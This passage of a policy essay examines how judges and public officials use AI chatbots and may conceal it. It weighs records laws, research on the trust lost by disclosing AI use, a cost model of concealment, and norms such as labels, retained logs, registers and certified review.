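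Other records requests have produced more material. In 2025, the Texas transport department released many conversations between its employees and ChatGPT. The study *GovChat* used records requests to collect 3,216 chat threads from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. These collections can show how officials use chatbots, but they overrepresent governments willing to release their logs, and officials with something to hide have more reason to refuse.

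The law on access to logs is unsettled. According to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, North Carolina's records law covers both the prompts officials write for work and the answers they receive. The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) states that prompts, drafts and chat logs can count as public records.

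Other authorities have found grounds to withhold officials' chats with AI. The US housing department refused to release prompts and answers used in making policy, saying they were part of its deliberations. Colorado Springs gave a similar reason for refusing a television station's request for its mayor's chats. Kentucky's records law exempts preliminary drafts and notes. The state attorney general's *25-ORD-365*, a decision about a request for ChatGPT history, quotes an explanation that officials may keep or destroy such papers as they like. By September 2026 no court had published a ruling on how records laws apply to officials' AI chats, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition.

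The usual argument for keeping advice private also applies to AI chat logs, because a mayor may stop asking for arguments against her own plan if opponents can publish the answers. The logs can also contain other people's secrets, but officials can redact those passages and release the rest. Washington cities did this with the logs that Sanford obtained, removing details of an active police investigation and sensitive computer code.

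Even a broad disclosure law can only release records that exist. The Washington Public Ports Association points out that users may be able to turn off a chatbot's history so that no log is kept. An official can also use a personal account that the employer cannot search, or delete a conversation before anyone requests it. An export that looks complete may therefore be missing the most important sessions. Some of the Washington logs end with the user asking ChatGPT, "How do I export my ChatGPT history?", so these officials apparently had to collect their own records.

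The tenant has a harder task, because records laws often do not cover judges' working papers. If her judge used a tool supplied by the court, the court's administrators might have a log. But she would probably need some evidence of AI use before she could see it, and a detector's flag on one order might not be enough.

### Judgments that leave no trace in the text

Suppose the judge uploads the tenant's file and asks a chatbot whether to believe her about the text message. The chatbot answers that her account is implausible. The judge accepts this without reading page 87 and writes the reasons by hand. The judge has delegated the judgment that decided the case, but a classifier or a predictability test would not detect this because every word in the order is the judge's own. A comparison with older opinions would correctly identify the judge as the writer.

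A different judge might read the whole file, decide to believe the landlord, write the reasons and ask a chatbot to improve the grammar. That order is much more likely to be flagged, although the judge delegated almost nothing. The text-based methods detect AI drafting, so a fall in flagged orders would not show that judges were relying less on AI for their decisions. They might instead be putting the chatbot's answers in their own words.

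*Who's Your Judge? (2025)* examines whether AI judgments can be recognised without relying on prose, by looking for patterns in groups of ratings, such as scores for how helpful or correct an answer is. A similar method might work for officials who score thousands of benefit claims on the same scale, but an eviction order contains only one decision, which is far too little to reveal a pattern.

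## Which norms could work

Software that detects AI-written text can't catch a judge who rewrites a chatbot's conclusion in their own words. Any norm against hidden delegation therefore depends on officials disclosing it, or on institutions keeping records that don't rely on officials' honesty. Officials often have a selfish reason to say nothing, because people trust them less when they admit to using AI.

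### What disclosure costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, two business-school researchers, measured how much trust people lose by disclosing AI use. Their 2025 paper, *The transparency dilemma*, covers 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Ober (2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

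People who disclosed using AI were trusted less even when they said that it had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output. Even participants who often used AI themselves trusted them less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so requiring everyone to disclose may not remove the penalty. But trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

These experiments covered teachers, firms and designers, among others. The closest test on judges is *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025). Its 1,800 American participants, a third each Black, Hispanic and White, read about a judge deciding on bail or a sentence. The judge relied on expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both.

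| Measure | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Fairness of the process (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Positive minus negative words chosen | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The differences in legitimacy are small, but the legitimacy scale included statements about judges in general, such as "Judges are fair and impartial", and one story is unlikely to change how much people agree with those. The words participants chose to describe what they had read are probably a better guide to one judge's reputation. By that measure, the judge lost some goodwill by using AI as an aid and most of it by leaving the decision to AI.

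Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants were more open to AI-assisted judging. The study's legitimacy scores are weak evidence for this, because Black participants rated judges higher overall and the effect of AI use did not differ significantly between the groups.

Voters seem harder to persuade. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, analysed surveys of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan from November 2024. Respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). Average support for AI that helps members of parliament take better decisions was 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. For AI or robots that take decisions for politicians, it was 1.40 and 2.21. Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest rating even to AI that helps members of parliament, although the question assumed that it would improve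 decisions.

Researchers disagree about why people object to AI use. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up to the Arizona experiments, found that people saw someone who disclosed AI use as less typical of their role, less committed and less authentic. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people considered human judges fairer than AI ones, mostly because they expected human judges to make more accurate and thorough decisions. A hearing and clearer reasons narrowed the gap. If accuracy is the main worry, disclosure should reduce trust less as models improve and people learn about the improvement. Better models won't help much if people think an official who uses AI isn't making an effort.

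### When concealment pays

Suppose an official cares only about reputation. Disclosing AI use costs *d*. Concealing it costs nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability *p* and then costs *s*. The expected cost of concealment is *p × s*, so the official discloses only if

*d < p × s*

With *d* = 5 and *s* = 30, the official would disclose only if *p*, the chance of exposure, exceeded 5 ÷ 30, or one in six. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much disclosure or exposure harms officials. The experiments support the assumption that exposure does more harm than disclosure, but if it did only 50% more, the chance of exposure would have to exceed two in three.

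Punishment alone may not work. In the model, if outsiders discover one hidden use in 50, *s* would have to exceed 250 before officials were better off disclosing. Raising the chance of exposure is probably easier than making the penalty that severe.

A New York bill, S.10741, would raise the penalty for some judicial errors. State Senator Michelle Hinchey sponsors it, according to Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Despite that headline, the bill does not forbid judges to use AI, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). It would make it misconduct to issue an order that relies on statutes or cases that don't exist. The state's judicial conduct commission would consider how culpable the judge was and whether the made-up sources affected the outcome.

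The bill would give judges a good reason to check citations. But it targets careless mistakes rather than concealment, so a judge who adopted a chatbot's analysis without reading it would be safe if every case it cited was real.

Concealment is also riskier for an official who does it repeatedly. If each of 50 orders has an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With *s* = 30, the expected loss is then about 19. A judge who could incur *d* just once, by announcing that the chambers use AI, would do better to do so. But the tenant would still not know from this announcement whether a chatbot had summarised her file.

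The model omits duty, which leads some officials to disclose even when it hurts them, and habit, which leads others to say nothing because they never thought about disclosing. It also assumes that the official knows about the AI use, but Judge Neals says he did not know when an intern in his chambers used ChatGPT. Finally, it treats *p* as fixed, but careful users are less likely to make the errors that expose them, so they have less reason to disclose.

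Politicians can see that openness attracts attention. President Lee drew criticism for sharing Gemini's answer. When journalists asked President Trump how he uses AI, he said, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to Han.

### Bans on AI for certain judgments

A ban would bar officials from using AI on particular questions, such as whether a witness is credible or how long a prison sentence should be. Quebec's chief judges favour this approach in their guidelines. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) defends the guidelines in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. She argues that Canada's Charter guarantees accused people an independent tribunal, and that a system whose reasoning is opaque even to its designers should not influence one. Zhang and Xu propose sorting judicial tasks by how much value judgment they involve and relying on models mainly for the technical ones.

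A ban on AI drafting would have stopped the law clerk who used Perplexity for Judge Wingate's restraining order only if the clerk had obeyed it. Judge Neals already had a ban, and his intern broke it. Officials can also get around a ban by rephrasing the request. A judge who may not ask whether a tenant is lying can ask for a "neutral list of inconsistencies in her account" and get much the same help.

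Bans also have a drawback when officials obey them. A judge, for example, would lose a second opinion that might reveal a prejudice or a missed argument. When officials disobey a ban, disclosing the use means admitting a breach, which raises *d* and makes concealment more attractive. Bans therefore make most sense for a few judgments that the public most wants a person to make, such as those about credibility and punishment.

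### A label on each document

The Inter-Parliamentary Union and the UK government both recommend labelling AI-assisted documents. A label would have made the most difference in Porto Alegre and Kingsland, where councillors voted on texts without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. With a label, Kingsland's council might have asked the water superintendent to check the fees before passing the ordinance, which it later rescinded.

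Some judges oppose mandatory disclosure. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, argues that it "creates a chilling effect" when judges need to experiment to learn, according to *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026). She prefers that judges explain their use voluntarily. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, also thinks mandatory rules are counterproductive. Braswell herself sets a good example, but judges with something to hide are the least likely to follow it.

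How well a disclosure rule works depends heavily on which uses of AI it covers. Mihalovich and Johnson report in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that the superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties require disclosure only for a document written entirely by generative AI. A judge could avoid disclosure by writing one sentence of the document. If a rule instead covered every use, including spelling correction, nearly every document would soon carry a disclosure, and readers would start to ignore the disclosures.

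A useful label would name the task and the part of the decision it affected, as Colombia's Constitutional Court requires. Braswell warns that a chatbot asked about employment discrimination may favour employers because the large firms that defend them publish more articles. A worker who knew a judge had asked such a question could look for that bias.

### A public register of tools

A court or council can publish a register of which AI tools it uses, for what tasks, and how it has tested them. US federal agencies already publish similar inventories, with large exemptions. Publishing a register takes little extra work, because the institution needs to know these things anyway.

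In Los Angeles, the public learned many of the details only because reporters filed records requests. The superior court had signed a contract worth about $314,000 to test Learned Hand, a tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to do a clerk's work. Six judges and their research attorneys were using it mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases. The contract also allowed tests on criminal motions, such as requests to exclude evidence. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, said she had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases.

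Judges and the public would have learned of these plans sooner from a register, but parties still could not have used it to find out whether the tool had worked on their case. The Los Angeles court said it was testing the tool only on motions that judges had already decided, though the contract permitted tests on live cases. Neither county would say whether plaintiffs knew about the tests. A register also misses officials' use of AI through personal accounts, and it becomes a formality if it lists product names without test results. Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published any results.

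### Logs that an appeal court or inspector can open

Under this norm, institutions would keep officials' requests and the model's answers for a fixed period, at least until the deadline for an appeal has passed. Pickering and colleagues recommend audit trails for parliaments, partly because earlier research suggests that such safeguards make the public more willing to accept AI in government. The logs could remain sealed unless an appeal court or an independent inspector had a reason to read them.

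Without a ready record, a court may have to investigate how AI errors got into a case. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's Court of Appeal decided in August 2026 to appoint a judge to do this for four criminal cases in Nevada County, where the prosecutor's office faced possible sanctions. A retained log could have settled part of the question quickly by showing who asked for what. Such a log might also have shortened the three months between the errors in Judge Wingate's order and his explanation.

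Random inspection would make logs more effective. In the example with *d* = 5 and *s* = 30, checking one order in ten would not be enough to make disclosure the better choice for an official, but checking one in five would, provided the inspector could recognise hidden use and announced it. No one would have to rely on AI-text detectors, which can harm innocent officials by wrongly flagging their work.

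Officials can still evade the log by using a private phone, or make it misleading by writing their requests with the inspector in mind. Logs may also make judges less candid in their requests. Sealing the logs reduces this problem, and so would a rule letting inspectors report how a judge used AI but not quote the judge's questions.

### A provisional view before consulting AI

An official can write down the likely outcome and the main reason for it before asking an AI adviser. If the final decision differs, a reviewer can see that the adviser may have changed it and ask why. The official can also compare the adviser's answer with their own.

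Colombia's Constitutional Court came close to endorsing this practice when it upheld Juan Manuel Padilla's ruling because he had decided the case before consulting ChatGPT. A dated note would be better evidence of that sequence than a judge's later account. A Los Angeles judge also raised the concern behind the norm, fearing that courts would use an AI system's tentative ruling as a reference point and "then get stuck to that initial analysis". The judge was discussing a possible use of the AI system Learned Hand on claims of racial bias, and the court says it has no plans to use it that way.

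Writing down a view before asking an AI for a recommendation helps only if the official forms that view from the evidence. A judge who reads a chatbot's summary that omits page 87, writes "tenant not credible" and then asks for a recommendation has followed the rule but has already been misled. Officials can also write the note afterwards, or write something as vague as "probably evict", which fits any reasoning. The court's system could date the notes automatically, but that would not ensure that officials had thought carefully about the case.

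Judges may also become attached to what they have written and ignore good advice. That risk seems acceptable for judgments about credibility, where the judge has seen the witness and the model often hasn't. It is less acceptable for points of law, where an overlooked precedent should change the judge's mind.

### Tools supplied by the institution

New York and England already restrict judges to approved tools, and New York also requires training before anyone uses them. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, wants to give "every single judge and staff attorney their own AI clerk". He sells such clerks, but his argument has merit because courts are struggling with backlogs and can test a tool for bias more systematically than they can test a person.

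Lee points out that Quebec's judges have no approved, secure tool, so a judge who wants even the help that the guidelines allow must use a commercial product. If courts forbid commercial products too, some judges will probably use them through their own accounts without telling anyone. An approved tool gives judges a legitimate alternative, and its log stays with the court.

In Kingsland, a city-supplied tool could have stored the ordinance's drafting history where councillors could find it, but it would not have made anyone look. Institutional tools also cost money and leave many officials with the same adviser, so its errors will be correlated across their decisions. A supplier can also influence which work the tool takes on. Klapper suggested that Riverside's court list the motions "that generate the most pain", which is a sensible way to find time savings but doesn't show which judgments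 the court should delegate.

### A named person who certifies review

Certification requires someone to sign a statement that they have checked the AI adviser's work. The courts of England and Wales already require judges to approve AI output, and the Civil Justice Council would use a similar requirement for lawyers' written arguments.

Kingsland's data centre ordinance probably needed this kind of certification most. If the city had required its water superintendent to certify the fees, the council would probably have learned about the mistakes before it voted. Asking the city manager to certify the whole text would have achieved less, because he already believed that the city's ordinances received human review.

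A general statement such as "I have reviewed this document" adds little to a signature, because a busy official who hasn't read the document will sign the statement anyway. A specific statement, such as "I have compared the summary with all 140 pages of the file", is harder to sign in good conscience without doing the work. The reviewer must also have time to do it. A junior clerk assigned to certify 30 court orders a day would mainly serve to take the blame for errors the clerk had no time to find.

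### The case against new rules

Confidentiality is the most familiar objection to disclosure. Braswell co-founded a judges-only forum so that judges can discuss AI candidly. The need for privacy is a strong argument against publishing every prompt, but not against telling the tenant that a model summarised her evidence.

Workload is a harder problem. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that speakers at a Stanford conference described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings and said that three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. Writing provisional notes at two minutes each would add three hours and 20 minutes to a morning with 100 cases. Judges would abandon the rule or copy the same note into every file.

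Slower courts also hurt tenants, some of whom wait months for repairs while their cases are pending. AI can especially help people without lawyers, and Braswell uses it to turn legal jargon into plain language when she explains a ruling from the bench. But people without lawyers are also the least likely to notice a bad summary. Courts should reserve notes and detailed review for contested judgments and use automatic logs for routine work.

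Rules that require officials to disclose AI use can be unfair to those who lack staff. A senator could have an aide write a speech without telling anyone, while a part-time councillor who used a chatbot would have to label it. The British Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat has criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT, warning them not to outsource their judgment. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* also reports supporters' view that AI could help members cope with large numbers of bills and public submissions.

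The unfairness is real, but it supports wider disclosure as much as it supports less. A council could require sponsors to name the main source of any draft, whether that was a chatbot, a lobbyist or another county. Under that rule, Kingsland's councillors would have learned about both ChatGPT and DeKalb's regulations. The rule would exempt routine help from an official's own staff, whom the institution already knows and supervises.

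The most radical objection is that only the quality of a decision should matter. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o was better than federal judges at following precedent and ignoring a defendant's likeability, and current models are far more capable. If AI advice makes rulings more accurate, a label that deters judges from using it could lead to more wrongful evictions.

But a court can't find out whether AI advice improves its decisions unless it records which decisions had such advice. It could then compare how often appeal courts overturn assisted and unassisted orders. The argument from quality therefore supports disclosure to the institution, even if it is also a reason not to label every order. The argument is weaker where there is no agreed measure of quality, as when a council chooses between libraries and road repairs.

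### Which norms to combine

The norms differ most in whether they still work when an official wants to hide AI use, and whether they can reveal delegated judgment that leaves no trace in the text.

| Norm | Works against an unwilling official? | Can reveal a judgment with no trace in the text? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No | No | Useful advice lost |
| Label | No | Only if it names the task | Lost trust |
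| Public register | Only for the institution's tools | No | Staff time, but little |
| Retained logs | Only for the institution's tools | Often | Less candid questions |
| Provisional view | No | Sometimes, if the view changed | Minutes per decision |
| Institutional tool | No | Only with logs | Money and shared errors |
| Certified review | No | No | Time and misplaced blame |

Logging is the most effective norm, but it works only if officials use a tool that keeps logs. A court that wants logs should therefore supply a tool good enough that judges have little reason to use their own. It could then add a short label when AI has summarised evidence or proposed an outcome, and a provisional note when the case depends on credibility.

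In the eviction case, the tenant would learn from the label that a model had summarised her file. Her lawyer could ask the appeal court to check the log, and the court would see that the summary left out page 87. If the judge wrote the note after reading the file, it might show that the judge had seen the photograph anyway and disbelieved the tenant for another reason. A judge who wanted to hide AI use could still consult a chatbot on a private phone, and this would probably come to light only if the judge admitted it or a witness reported it.
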